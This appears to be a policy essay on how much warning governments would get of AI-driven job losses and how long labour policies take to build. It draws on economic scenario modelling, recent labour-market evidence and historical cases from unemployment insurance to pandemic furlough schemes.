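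Three numbers determine how much AI raises productivity. The first is the share of tasks that AI can affect (m), the second is how often people actually use it for those tasks (d), and the third is the gain each time they do (a, measured in logarithms). Labour receives about 60 per cent of income before AI, and as a first approximation

productivity gain ≈ 0.6 × m × d × a

In the extreme scenario m is 0.5, d is 0.6 and a is 0.8 by 2030, which gives about 14.4 per cent. The full model gives 13.4 per cent. Output rises by much more, because high returns attract investment and the capital stock ends up 56 per cent larger than it would be without AI.

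Korinek and colleagues also assume that tasks complement each other, so that plenty of one only partly makes up for a shortage of another. This is a weaker form of Amdahl's law. When AI makes a task cheaper, firms want more of it, and in the model, this extra demand absorbs half the labour saved when AI assists a worker.

The modest scenario also assumes that half of AI use replaces the worker, and that one new task for people appears for every two that AI takes over. The extreme scenario assumes that 90 per cent of use replaces the worker and that no new tasks appear. Displaced cognitive workers can look for jobs in other occupations, but they are much less likely to find one there than in their own. The extreme scenario assumes that changing occupation is about four times as hard as it is now.

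The results for the start of 2030 are as follows.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
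| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

News reports and summaries often repeat three figures from the extreme scenario: growth of 15.4 per cent, a 21.5 per cent fall in cognitive employment and 11.9 per cent unemployment. All three are in the technical paper, but the growth rate covers only the twelve months before January 2030, and employment in other occupations rises.

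Korinek and colleagues say that the scenarios are not predictions and attach no probabilities to them, so the extreme scenario is no reason to think 11.9 per cent unemployment is likely. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answers imply an economy close to the substantial scenario. The survey measures public opinion and does not make that scenario more probable.

The model also does not calculate the effects of recursive self-improvement. Korinek and colleagues choose the speed of AI progress themselves, and note that any gains from self-improvement are "hard-coded" into the assumed productivity gains. The model does let AI speed up research in general, but this raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 per cent by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language guide to the model, explains that the extreme scenario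 would probably require both recursively self-improving AI and rapid adoption.

The unemployment figure depends heavily on how fast wages adjust. Korinek and colleagues assume that cognitive wages close half of the gap to their market level each year. If they closed only a tenth of the gap each year, overall unemployment in the extreme scenario would reach 15.2 per cent. If they adjusted at once, unemployment would be only 3.1 per cent, but cognitive wages would be 42 per cent lower than without AI. A government that watched only unemployment could therefore miss a severe loss of income.

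Wages also depend on the supply of capital. If investors responded much less to high returns, average wages in the extreme scenario would be 9.2 per cent lower than without AI, instead of 9.7 per cent higher.

Korinek and colleagues' model leaves out recessions, financial crises, policy responses and rapid progress in robotics. It also leaves out the fall in spending when many people lose their income, which could cause further job losses. The model assumes that displaced workers who change occupation earn the normal wage in their new occupation immediately, so it understates how much they lose. Some economists who reviewed a draft doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all, and some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment. More than one reviewer thought the model might underestimate how much AI could accelerate technological progress.

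The scenarios barely differ before 2028, which is the most important result for warning time. Almost all of the divergence comes in the next two years. If the economy were on the extreme path now, output and employment would look much as they would on the modest path.

### What the labour market shows now

The best-known evidence that AI already affects jobs is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). It compares occupations that are more and less exposed to AI, using records from ADP, which runs payrolls for roughly one in six American workers. The latest update, *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), finds no economy-wide job losses linked to AI. However, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations is 19 per cent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations. The gap was 15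 per cent a year earlier. Experienced workers have no comparable gap.

The 19 per cent figure is a relative decline, so it does not mean that 19 per cent of these jobs have disappeared. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of young people fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the others. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, a gap of 19 per cent. About half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

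Firms seem to be hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, and in those that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures. Employment has grown among experienced workers in occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice. This pattern fits the idea that AI replaces beginners' knowledge before experts' knowledge.

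Other causes are possible. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed higher interest rates, and other critics blamed excessive hiring by technology firms during the pandemic. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn't Happened* (2026) points out that summer hiring of teenagers also slowed in sectors that AI barely touches.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening well after interest rates peaked and remains when they exclude technology firms. But they also report that it shrinks when they account for education, that some of the differences began before generative AI came into wide use, and that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They describe their findings as patterns, not estimates of AI's effect. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young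 workers in the United States and Britain. In a review, the think tank Brookings still considers it premature to say that AI has harmed particular groups. The evidence is fairly strong that young workers in exposed occupations have fallen behind, but much weaker that AI is the main cause.

In July 2026, however, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics and a co-author of the scenarios, found no significant effect of AI on the American labour market as a whole, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*. Unemployment was 4.2 per cent in June, and it had risen no faster among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate than among other workers.

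McCrory did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within the next year. His chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned in May 2025 that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 per cent within one to five years. McCrory accepted, though, that hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI had weakened, and that recursive self-improvement could change the outlook.

McCrory and the Stanford researchers can both be right because they measure different things. Official statistics usually classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who never gets a first job as a programmer does not count as an unemployed programmer, and may be working in a shop.

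Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). Nine in ten said that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three, while employees expected employment to rise by 0.5 per cent. The executives' forecasts are much closer to the modest scenario than to the other two, but they used AI for only 1.5 hours a week on average, so many may not know how fast it is changing.

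### Whether labour statistics warn too late

The main figures are published quickly. The American government released its estimates for November 2026 on 4 December. Statistics on AI itself take longer. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026), the bureau began asking firms detailed questions about AI on 17 November 2025 and released the answers on 7 May 2026. In November 2025 it also widened its basic question from AI use in producing goods or services to AI use in any business function, so earlier and later figures are not directly comparable.

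Random variation in the monthly jobs figures causes more trouble than delay. Economists expected employers to add about 90,000 jobs in November, but PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports a small loss. A month earlier, the government put October's job gains at 165,000 and raised its August and September figures by a combined 84,000, according to PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026). In December it cut the September figure by 57,000 and the October figure by 21,000, according to Gould's *A weakening labor market*.

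Meanwhile, unemployment fell to 4.0 per cent, from 4.5 per cent a year earlier. In *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*, Carbonaro (2026) quotes an economist who says the country needs fewer new jobs to maintain full employment because the workforce is ageing and immigration is lower. In *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, Berger (2026) treats the fall in jobs as ordinary monthly noise. Confidently identifying any effects of AI in these figures would take many months of data.

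Revisions to productivity figures can also change economists' conclusions long after the period the figures cover. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Alex Imas first wrote that the gains found in studies of individual workers had not appeared in the national statistics. He changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision to past data.

Totals can also hide a badly affected group. GPA's *[US] Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment* summarises the Stanford data for workers of all ages, whose employment in the most exposed occupations grew by about 4 per cent after November 2022. Employment of young workers in those occupations fell.

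Total employment figures can hide large losses in a small group of jobs. Suppose a group with 2 per cent of all jobs loses a fifth of them over three and a half years. Total employment falls by 0.4 per cent, which in an economy with 160 million jobs is about 15,000 jobs a month. By comparison, the December revisions changed the estimates for September and October by an average of 39,000 jobs each. Data broken down by age and occupation would show the loss much sooner, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* now provides such figures.

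The most serious problem is that job losses from automation may come in bursts. Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu, in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, found that most of the decline in routine jobs in the United States since the 1980s happened during recessions. A firm with plenty of orders has little reason to dismiss trained staff, even if a machine could do their work. When orders fall, it cuts jobs, and when orders recover, it may use the machine instead of rehiring.

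If AI follows this pattern, employment could look healthy for years while the number of jobs that firms could do without keeps growing. In a recession, firms would then cut those jobs within months, and officials might at first mistake the losses for an ordinary downturn. McCrory's finding doesn't rule this out, because it comes from an economy near full employment. But AI may not follow the pattern, because the earlier losses involved other technologies and mostly other kinds of work, and the slowdown in hiring young people has happened without a recession.

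Overall unemployment is therefore likely to give little warning, so any policy triggered by it may start late. More detailed labour data can provide earlier warning, but the disagreement over young workers shows how long people can argue about what the data mean.

### How much time slow adoption provides

Even if AI speeds up research, the time needed to develop and adopt products may give governments time to prepare. Suppose that developing a new kind of model takes two years, turning it into a product takes one, and widespread adoption takes five, for a total of eight years. If AI makes the research ten times as fast and changes nothing else, the process still takes 6.2 years. By Amdahl's law, even instant research would leave six years.

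Current figures support this reply. Around three years after ChatGPT appeared, fewer than one in five American firms used AI. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 per cent of tasks and that people used it for a tenth of those, or about 1.4 per cent of all tasks. That share would have to grow 21-fold in three and a half years to reach the extreme scenario's 30 per cent by 2030, and such growth would be hard to miss if anyone measured it.

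In the model, the extreme path would already be clearly different from the others at the start of 2028, two years before unemployment reached 11.9 per cent. AI would then be involved in about 7.5 per cent of tasks on the extreme path, 4 per cent on the substantial path and 2 per cent on the modest one. Even in mid-2027, the extreme path's share would be more than twice that of the modest path.

But no agency measures this share across the economy, so Korinek and colleagues had to judge it from data on the use of Claude and surveys of firms. They think better data could show within a year or two which scenario is closest to reality.

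The possible signals differ in how early and how clearly they would appear. The timings below are rough judgements, because no economy has yet gone through the whole sequence from faster AI research to effects on jobs.

| Signal | Likely warning before large job losses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI research speeds up | Possibly several years | Gains may stay narrow, and companies hold the data |
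| Models improve faster at ordinary work | Perhaps a few years | Tests may leave out the slow parts of jobs |
| AI does a fast-growing share of tasks | About two years in the extreme scenario | Nobody measures it across the economy |
| More firms plan to use AI | At least six months | Counts firms, not the work that AI does |
| Firms hire fewer young people in exposed jobs | Anything from months to years | The cause is hard to establish |
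| Overall unemployment rises | Little or none | The losses have already begun |

Adoption may also speed up. A firm new to AI has to choose a product, connect it to its systems and train its staff, but a firm that has already done this can often switch to a better model with little extra work. If broad capabilities improved suddenly after most large firms had installed AI tools, the years of slow adoption would already be over. Slow adoption therefore gives the most time to prepare now, while few firms use AI for much of their work.

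The earliest signals are the least likely to persuade a government to spend money. For example, METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before does not establish that office workers will lose their jobs. On the extreme path, a government might have about two years' warning if it acts on faster growth in AI's share of tasks, but only a few months, or none, if it waits for unemployment to rise.

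## How long policies take to build and workers take to recover

Two years of warning would be more than enough for some policies and far too short for others. Four delays separate the start of an economic problem from effective help. The recognition delay lasts until officials accept that the problem needs a new policy. The decision delay then lasts until they pass a law or make another binding commitment. The implementation delay lasts until the first payments go out or the first rules apply, and the effect delay lasts until the policy reaches most of the people who need it.

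Lead time starts when officials accept that a policy is needed, and it includes the time to decide on the policy, implement it and see it take effect. Any delay in recognising the need comes before lead time and uses up warning time. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) explain in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* why governments that wait and see often act late. Economists need time to collect and analyse data, and once they understand a change, politicians still have to agree on a response.

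### Unemployment insurance in the United States

The American stock market crashed in October 1929, but most states did not pay regular unemployment benefits until 1938. Unemployment insurance was already a familiar idea. Britain had a national scheme from 1911, and *Unemployment insurance system marks its 50th anniversary* (Rosbrow, 1985) describes bills that copied it in Massachusetts in 1916 and New York in 1921, both of which failed. Every Wisconsin legislature from 1921 to 1931 considered an unemployment insurance bill.

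States hesitated to create unemployment insurance partly because taxing employers to pay for benefits might drive them to other states, as Price (1985) explains in *Unemployment Insurance, Then and Now, 1935-85*. Only Wisconsin enacted a law before 1935. Its governor signed it in 1932, but the state paid no benefits until 1936 because it first had to set up an administration and collect a reserve from employers.

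President Franklin Roosevelt appointed a Committee on Economic Security in June 1934, when between 11 and 15 million Americans were out of work. The committee reported in January 1935, and Roosevelt signed the Social Security Act that August. The act dealt with competition between states by taxing employers in every state and letting them offset up to 90 per cent of the federal tax with payments into an approved state scheme.

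By July 1937 every state had passed an unemployment insurance law. Most began paying benefits in 1938 and the rest in 1939. The Washington Employment Security Department's *Our history* dates that state's first benefits to 1939, more than nine years after the 1929 crash. In 1938 the state schemes still covered fewer than two-thirds of employed wage and salary workers.

Recognition took about half of those nine years, even though everyone had noticed the unemployment. Politicians disagreed about whether insurance was the right remedy and which level of government should provide it, and better statistics would not have settled either question.

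About three and a half years passed between the committee's appointment and the first payments in most states. The states needed part of that time to build up reserves before they could pay anyone. A government willing to borrow, or to pay benefits out of general taxes, could have started sooner.

### Norway's oil fund and the EU's AI Act

Norway announced its first big oil discovery in December 1969. Norges Bank Investment Management's *The history* lists the steps that followed. In 1974 the finance ministry sent parliament a report on how to use the wealth. In 1983 a committee proposed a fund from which the government would spend only the real return. Parliament passed the law creating the fund in 1990. According to News in English, the ministry made the first deposit on 31 May 1996, more than 26 years after the discovery.

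The six years between the law and the first deposit exaggerate how slowly the Norwegian government works, because nobody was waiting for a payment from the fund and a government can save only when it has money to spare. Norway's case is relevant mainly to proposals to give the public a share of AI's profits through a similar fund, which Dynan and colleagues discuss. Such a fund needs decades to grow. When Norway's reached 10,000 billion kroner in 2019, about half of its value came from investment returns.

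The European Union's AI Act has also taken years, although it regulates companies and involves no payments to people. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and the final text came out in July 2024. The strictest requirements, for systems the act classes as high-risk, were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and August 2027 for those inside regulated products, according to the law firm Cobalt. The EU has now moved those dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

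Missing technical standards were one reason for the postponement. Companies that follow an official standard can presume that they comply with the law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked for the standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026. The postponement became law on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

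Some of the act took effect much sooner. Bans on certain practices applied from February 2025, and rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, applied from August 2025. The Commission's original proposal had no chapter on these models. Parliament and the member states added one during the negotiations, so a quicker law might have left them out.

### Payments within weeks in 2020

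Governments acted much faster in the pandemic, which is the best evidence that policies don't have to take years. In the United States, new claims for unemployment benefits passed 3 million in one week of March 2020, more than four times the previous record. The Senate passed the CARES Act 96 to 0, and President Trump signed it on 27 March, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance*.

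The CARES Act added $600 a week to every unemployment benefit and gave 13 extra weeks to people whose benefits had run out. It also copied an older scheme for disaster victims to create a programme for the self-employed and others the ordinary system left out. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *CARES Act Measures Strengthening Unemployment Insurance Should Continue While Need Remains*, Americans received $48 billion in unemployment benefits in April and $94 billion by the end of May.

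The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2021) later audited how the states carried out the programmes. CBS News reports that the states took an average of 25 days to make the first $600 payment, 38 days to pay the first self-employed claimant and 50 days to pay the first extended benefit. In New Hampshire, self-employed workers waited three days on average, according to a second CBS News report.

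Nextgov's *Legacy tech hindered delivery of unemployment benefits during the pandemic, IG finds* (2021) reports that the auditors found a "clear correlation" between modern computer systems and fast first payments. Seven weeks is quick for a new programme but a long time to go without income. For regular claims, federal guidance says states should make 87 per cent of first payments within two weeks, or three in some cases.

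 Nextgov gives the limits as seven or 14 days, which would make the delays look even longer.

Congress added a flat amount to unemployment benefits because states' old computers could not quickly adjust it for each worker. It chose $600 a week because that amount, added to the average benefit of $378 at the end of 2019, would roughly replace the average worker's wage. Some senators wanted to cap each person's total at their previous pay, but the Senate Republican Policy Committee's *Helping Unemployed Americans* (2020) reports that states said they would need six to eight months to set up their systems for that.

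Most senators in the committee's party had voted for the cap, but Reuters' *Aging tech means raises for some Americans who lose jobs* (2020) gives the same explanation for the flat payment. More than half the states still used mainframes running COBOL, a programming language from 1959, and these systems could not calculate a different supplement for each worker. As a result, about two-thirds of eligible unemployed workers stood to receive more than they had earned working, according to University of Chicago researchers whom the committee cites.

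Britain announced its furlough scheme on 20 March 2020. Employers could put staff on temporary leave while the government paid 80 per cent of their wages, up to £2,500 a month. Claims opened on 20 April, and Tax Journal reports that money claimed that day reached employers by 28 April. The National Audit Office's *Implementing employment support schemes in response to the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) found that the tax authority, HMRC, built the computer system in four weeks. HMRC's major IT projects normally take 18 to 21 months.

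HMRC could move so fast because it already had nearly up-to-date payroll records for employees. Davies, summarising a talk by the scheme's inventor, Tim Leunig, for the research foundation Nesta, writes that these records let officials design the scheme within days. According to Leunig, the United States could not have done the same because it did not collect tax data throughout the year.

Britain's self-employed workers dealt with the same tax authority in the same crisis, but they filed tax returns only once a year. The government announced their support scheme on 26 March and opened it 48 days later, on 13 May. The furlough scheme took 31 days. About 200,000 people who had recently become self-employed could not claim because they had not yet filed a return that HMRC could check.

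Speed also depended on luck. The government had planned little for the economic effects of a pandemic, and Leunig knew about Germany's wage-support scheme only because German embassy staff had described it to him a few weeks earlier. The National Audit Office compared Britain with nine other countries and found that the others generally got support out faster, but eight of the nine had an existing scheme to adapt.

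The National Audit Office concluded in *Delivery of employment support schemes in response to the COVID-19 pandemic* that the schemes had protected jobs, but that designing them quickly had led to flaws, fraud and error. Credit Connect's *Covid-19 rescue schemes lost £4.5bn to error and fraud* (2022) puts the losses at about 4.6 per cent of the £96.9 billion the government spent.

### Deciding quickly and delivering quickly

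Politicians decided quickly in 2020 because the shock was sudden and its cause was obvious. They also expected the emergency to pass, so they could approve large sums without committing to permanent spending. The $600 supplement, for example, was due to end after four months.

Job losses from AI might be much harder to agree about. They could build up gradually, and economists already dispute why firms are hiring fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI. Politicians would disagree about whether they were seeing a passing downturn or a permanent change. In the 1930s, even years of obvious mass unemployment did not produce quick agreement on insurance.

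Delivering the money depended much more on the systems governments had already built. Britain had good payroll records, so it could pay a share of each employee's wage. American states had a working benefits system that ran on old software, so they could add the same amount to everyone's payment within weeks but could not adjust it to each person's earnings. Governments can improve such systems in advance, even if they cannot control how quickly future politicians will agree.

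A government with two years' warning could easily raise existing benefits in time. It would also have time to set up the calculation of individual amounts, for which American states wanted six to eight months. A major new computer system might only just be ready, since building it would take 18 to 21 months and leave only a few months to pass the law. A new national insurance scheme would arrive too late if it took three and a half years, as the American one did.

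New institutions could therefore plausibly take longer to set up than the warning time allows, but the case for this is weak for increases in existing benefits. If officials wait for unemployment to rise before they act, even the changes that take six to eight months could come too late.

These cases are not a random sample, so their average would not be a reliable estimate of the typical lead time. The fast ones also involved an unusually simple task, sending people money until they could go back to work. Furlough makes sense only if the old job is likely to return. Neither the American nor the British scheme had to train millions of people for different occupations.

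### How long displaced workers take to recover

People who lose a long-held job often earn less for many years, even after they find another. In a 1993 study, Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan followed experienced workers in Pennsylvania who had left struggling firms and found long-term losses averaging about 25 per cent of earnings a year. Dynan and colleagues cite the study as the seminal paper in a large literature with similar findings.

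Suppose a worker who earned $40,000 a year spends six months unemployed and then takes a job that pays $30,000. Unemployment insurance typically replaces about half of the old wage for up to 26 weeks, so the worker receives about $10,000 of the $20,000 lost while out of work. If the lower pay lasts ten years, the worker loses another $100,000, which unemployment insurance doesn't cover.

Laid-off workers lose much more income when unemployment is high. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter (2011) studied American men who lost established jobs in mass layoffs, and added up their lost earnings over the following two decades. Men laid off when national unemployment was below 6 per cent lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings, while those laid off when it was above 8 per cent lost 2.8 years. Some of the difference may reflect which firms and workers suffer layoffs in a recession,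 but a shortage of other jobs is clearly part of the reason.

If AI removes jobs mainly during recessions, as earlier automation often did, many people will lose their jobs just when other jobs are hardest to find.

Mei and Rindels (2026) estimate that people who lose jobs to technology suffer larger long-term losses than people who lose them for other reasons. Dynan and colleagues cite Braxton and Taska (2023), who attribute nearly half of the average fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. Workers who lack the skills for new jobs in their own occupation often move to a worse-paid one.

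Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) found that ten years after mechanical switches replaced telephone operators, the former operators tended to be in lower-paying occupations or to have stopped working. But The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* points out that young people who might once have become operators found other work.

Losing a job can also damage people's health. Dynan and colleagues report one estimate that death rates among long-serving male workers rose sharply in the year after they lost their jobs and stayed higher for at least two decades. Researchers found that plant closures in Austria led to more hospital treatment for men's mental health problems, but the increase was small in economic terms.

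### The China shock

The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson studied how the surge in imports of Chinese manufactured goods in the 2000s affected American workers. They compared local areas by how much their industries competed with those imports. The surge levelled off around 2010, but in 2019 the more exposed areas still had lower employment rates and incomes per person than they would otherwise have had.

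In a 2025 study, Autor and colleagues followed individual workers as well as places. The number of jobs in the exposed areas had fully recovered, but Dynan and colleagues explain that this was almost entirely because new people entered the local workforce, rather than because people who had lost jobs found work again. A government that watched only the number of jobs in each area would have thought the problem had solved itself.

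Recognition of the problem was also slow. According to Dynan and colleagues, much of the debate about how to respond began only after many of the economic and social effects were deeply entrenched. By then, even a fast payment system would have come too late to help people in the first years after they lost their jobs.

### Trade Adjustment Assistance

The US Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance for people who lost jobs because of trade in 1962, nearly forty years before the China shock. Over the years, the programme offered up to three years of paid training, longer unemployment benefits for people in training, and help with looking for work or moving house.

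Workers aged 50 and over could also receive wage insurance, which paid half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. The worker in the earlier example, whose pay fell by $10,000 a year, would have received $5,000 a year, or $10,000 of the $100,000 lost over ten years.

The evidence on the programme is better than its reputation might suggest. Hyman (2022) estimated that its training and other support raised participants' wages, employment and earnings over the next decade, though the gain in annual earnings had faded by the end of it. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) found that eligibility for wage insurance substantially increased short-run employment and earnings. An earlier study found no notable difference in long-run earnings, so wage insurance seems to help people return to work without fully restoring their careers.

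Results from other American training programmes are mixed. The more successful ones screen applicants and prepare them for particular industries with plenty of local vacancies. Such programmes need time to find employers, design courses and recruit trainees, who then need months or years to finish. Retraining can therefore take a long time after the first payment to have its intended effect, even when the programme already exists.

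Trade Adjustment Assistance also shows that early preparation can fail, because a programme started decades before a crisis may be too limited when the crisis comes, or may no longer exist. The programme existed before the China shock, but the exposed areas still suffered for years. Congress later let its authorisation lapse, so people who lost jobs after 30 June 2022 cannot receive its benefits.

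To give aid to workers who lost jobs because of trade, officials had to decide whether trade had caused each job loss. This rule would be awkward to copy for AI, because AI's part in a layoff would often be harder to establish. Ordinary unemployment insurance avoids the problem because it does not require officials to identify the economic cause of a layoff.

### How far these cases apply to AI

The China shock was concentrated in particular places, while AI would tend to affect particular occupations across the country. Dynan and colleagues think whole towns are therefore less likely to decline as shops close and tax revenue falls. A displaced office worker in a prosperous city might still struggle to find a job that fits their skills.

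AI may also affect different workers. Jacobson and colleagues studied experienced workers, whereas the clearest signs of trouble in occupations exposed to AI are among people aged 22 to 25. The 25 per cent figure does not apply to someone who never got a first job as a programmer, because they have no long-held job to lose. If AI later replaces experienced staff, the earlier studies will become more relevant.

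Dynan and colleagues also cite Manning and Aguirre (2026), who estimated how easily people in different occupations could move to other work. Workers in exposed occupations were more adaptable on average, but millions of them, many in clerical and administrative jobs, would still struggle.

When demand for an occupation falls slowly, some workers retire and young people choose other careers, so fewer people are laid off and need new jobs at once than when it falls quickly. Hyman suggests that the benefits of retraining fade because technology keeps changing which skills employers want. Rapid AI progress could make those benefits fade sooner, and could also automate the jobs people had retrained for.

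On the other hand, AI could make the economy much richer. A displaced office worker might then do well by moving into one of the occupations where wages rise sharply in the extreme scenario for 2030. The scenario assumes that such workers would immediately earn the normal wage in their new occupation, but the research on lasting losses gives good reason to doubt this.

Governments also have better tools than they did in the 1930s, including benefit systems, tax records and the experience of 2020, so nine years is a poor forecast of how long emergency payments would take. That figure is still relevant to policies that need new institutions, particularly if voters and politicians disagree about whether to adopt them.

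The table gives approximate times for the policy cases, with the total running to the last stage that has a date.

| Case | Recognition | Decision | Implementation | Effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US unemployment insurance, from the 1929 crash | 4.7 years | 1.2 years | 2.5 years to payments in most states | About 1 year to payments in every state | More than 9 years |
| Wisconsin's unemployment insurance, from 1921 | Not dated | 11 years | 4 years | Not dated | 15 years |
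| Norway's oil fund, from the 1969 discovery | 4 years | 16 years | 6 years | Decades of growth | 26 years to the first deposit |
| EU AI Act, from the 2021 proposal | Before 2021 | 3 years | 4 years to the last high-risk rules | Not yet known | 7 years |
| US CARES Act benefits, from mid-March 2020 | Days | Less than 2 weeks | 25 to 50 days on average | Weeks | 0.1 to 0.2 years to first payments |
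| UK furlough scheme, from mid-March 2020 | Days | Less than 1 week | 39 days | Weeks | 0.1 years to first payments |

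## Why acting too late can cost more than acting too early

A government may not have time to build some policies between the warning and the job losses. But preparing early costs money, which would be wasted if the losses never came. Before starting now, the government has to weigh that waste against what it would lose by being unprepared.

### A rule for deciding whether to start

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what the decision depends on. Let a be the chance that AI has large economic effects within the period a programme would cover, say the next ten years. Let s be the chance that, if those effects come, the warning is too short to build the programme in time. Let B be the loss the programme would avert, and c its cost.

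Preparing now costs a government c whether or not the effects of recursive self-improvement come. Waiting costs nothing if they never come, but results in the loss B if they come too quickly for the government to prepare.

| What happens | Chance | Cost of preparing now | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No large effects | 1 − a | c | 0 |
| Large effects, enough warning | a(1 − s) | c | c |
| Large effects, too little warning | a·s | c | B |

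On average, preparing now costs c, and waiting costs a·s·B + a(1 − s)·c. Preparing now is therefore cheaper if

a·s·B > c·[1 − a(1 − s)]

The left side is the expected loss from being unprepared. The right side is the expected saving from waiting, because a government that waits pays c only if the effects come with enough warning.

Suppose the programme costs 1, would avert a loss of 50 if AI has large effects, and has an even chance of coming too late if the government waits. If the chance of large effects is 10 per cent, waiting adds 2.5 to the expected loss and saves an expected 0.95 in programme costs, so the government should prepare now. If the chance is 2 per cent, waiting adds 0.5 and saves 0.99, so it should wait. The break-even chance is just under 4 per cent.

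Forecasters with the same median arrival date can disagree about whether to prepare now, because they can assign different chances to large effects in the next ten years. With the numbers above, a forecaster who puts that chance at 10 per cent should favour preparing now, and one who puts it at zero should not.

The answer also varies by policy, because s depends on lead time. A government can raise existing benefits within weeks, so s is close to zero and there is little reason to raise them early. For a national insurance scheme that takes several years to set up, s might be 0.9, and the break-even chance falls to about 2 per cent.

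Nobody has measured B for any AI policy. With s = 0.5, the loss averted must be at least 19 times the cost of the programme if the chance of large effects is 10 per cent, and at least 99 times if the chance is 2 per cent. Even a large total loss may not meet these demanding ratios, because B includes only the part of the loss that the programme would prevent.

Delaying some preparations could plausibly do more harm than making them too early. People who lose established jobs can earn less for decades, and late payments cannot restore the years in which they might have found a better job. Schemes set up in haste can also lose money, as Britain's pandemic employment schemes did through fraud and error, some of which better preparation might have avoided.

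Preparing early also has costs that continue after the initial spending. Staff need training, software needs updating, and a programme that nobody uses may lose its funding. If upkeep costs 0.1 a year, the total cost over ten years doubles to 2. In the example with a 10 per cent chance, preparing would still cost less than waiting, which costs 2.55 on average, but by a much smaller margin.

### When early measures fit badly

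Officials who prepare early must design a programme before they know which jobs AI will affect. The first draft of the EU's AI Act, for instance, had no chapter on general-purpose models. Suppose a programme designed today would avert only a share f of the loss, while one designed after a clear signal would avert all of it.

If the government can revise the early programme when the signal comes, the poor fit matters only if there is no time to revise it. The left side of the rule becomes a·s·f·B. With a 10 per cent chance of large effects and f = 0.4, this is 1.0, just above the 0.95 on the right, so preparing early still satisfies the rule. The calculation assumes that revision is free. If revision cost as much as starting again, preparing now would cost exactly the same as waiting.

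If the government cannot revise the programme, the poor fit remains even when the warning is long. The left side is then a·B·(f + s − 1), which is −0.5. Waiting would be better even if the early programme were free, because it averts 40 per cent of the loss, whereas waiting gives an even chance of averting all of it.

A government should therefore be much more willing to start early on things it can change later. It can redesign a survey or rewrite a draft law fairly easily, but withdrawing a permanent benefit that millions of people rely on is much harder, even if the benefit turns out to help the wrong people.

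It can also spend a little now to shorten the lead time and leave the main decision for later. Suppose spending 0.2 on payment systems and draft legislation cuts s from 0.5 to 0.2. This lowers the expected cost of waiting by a × 0.3 × (B − c), which is about 1.5 at a 10 per cent chance of large effects and 0.3 at a 2 per cent chance. The spending is worthwhile in both cases, even though the full programme failed the test at 2 per cent.

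### The value of keeping a choice open

In economics, option value is the gain from keeping a choice open while waiting for more information. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and a separate paper by Claude Henry that year introduced the idea to environmental economics. Both papers considered land that a developer could build on but never restore.

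Suppose a resort in a wild valley would bring future benefits of 60. The untouched valley is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing, so it is worth 50 on average. An analyst who compares the averages would choose the resort. But if people will soon learn the valley's true value, they can wait, then preserve it if it is worth 100 and build if it is worth nothing. Waiting gives them 100 half the time and 60 the other half, for an average of 80.

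Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. If D is the future benefit of development, P is the future benefit of preservation and E is the average over possible outcomes, then

option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

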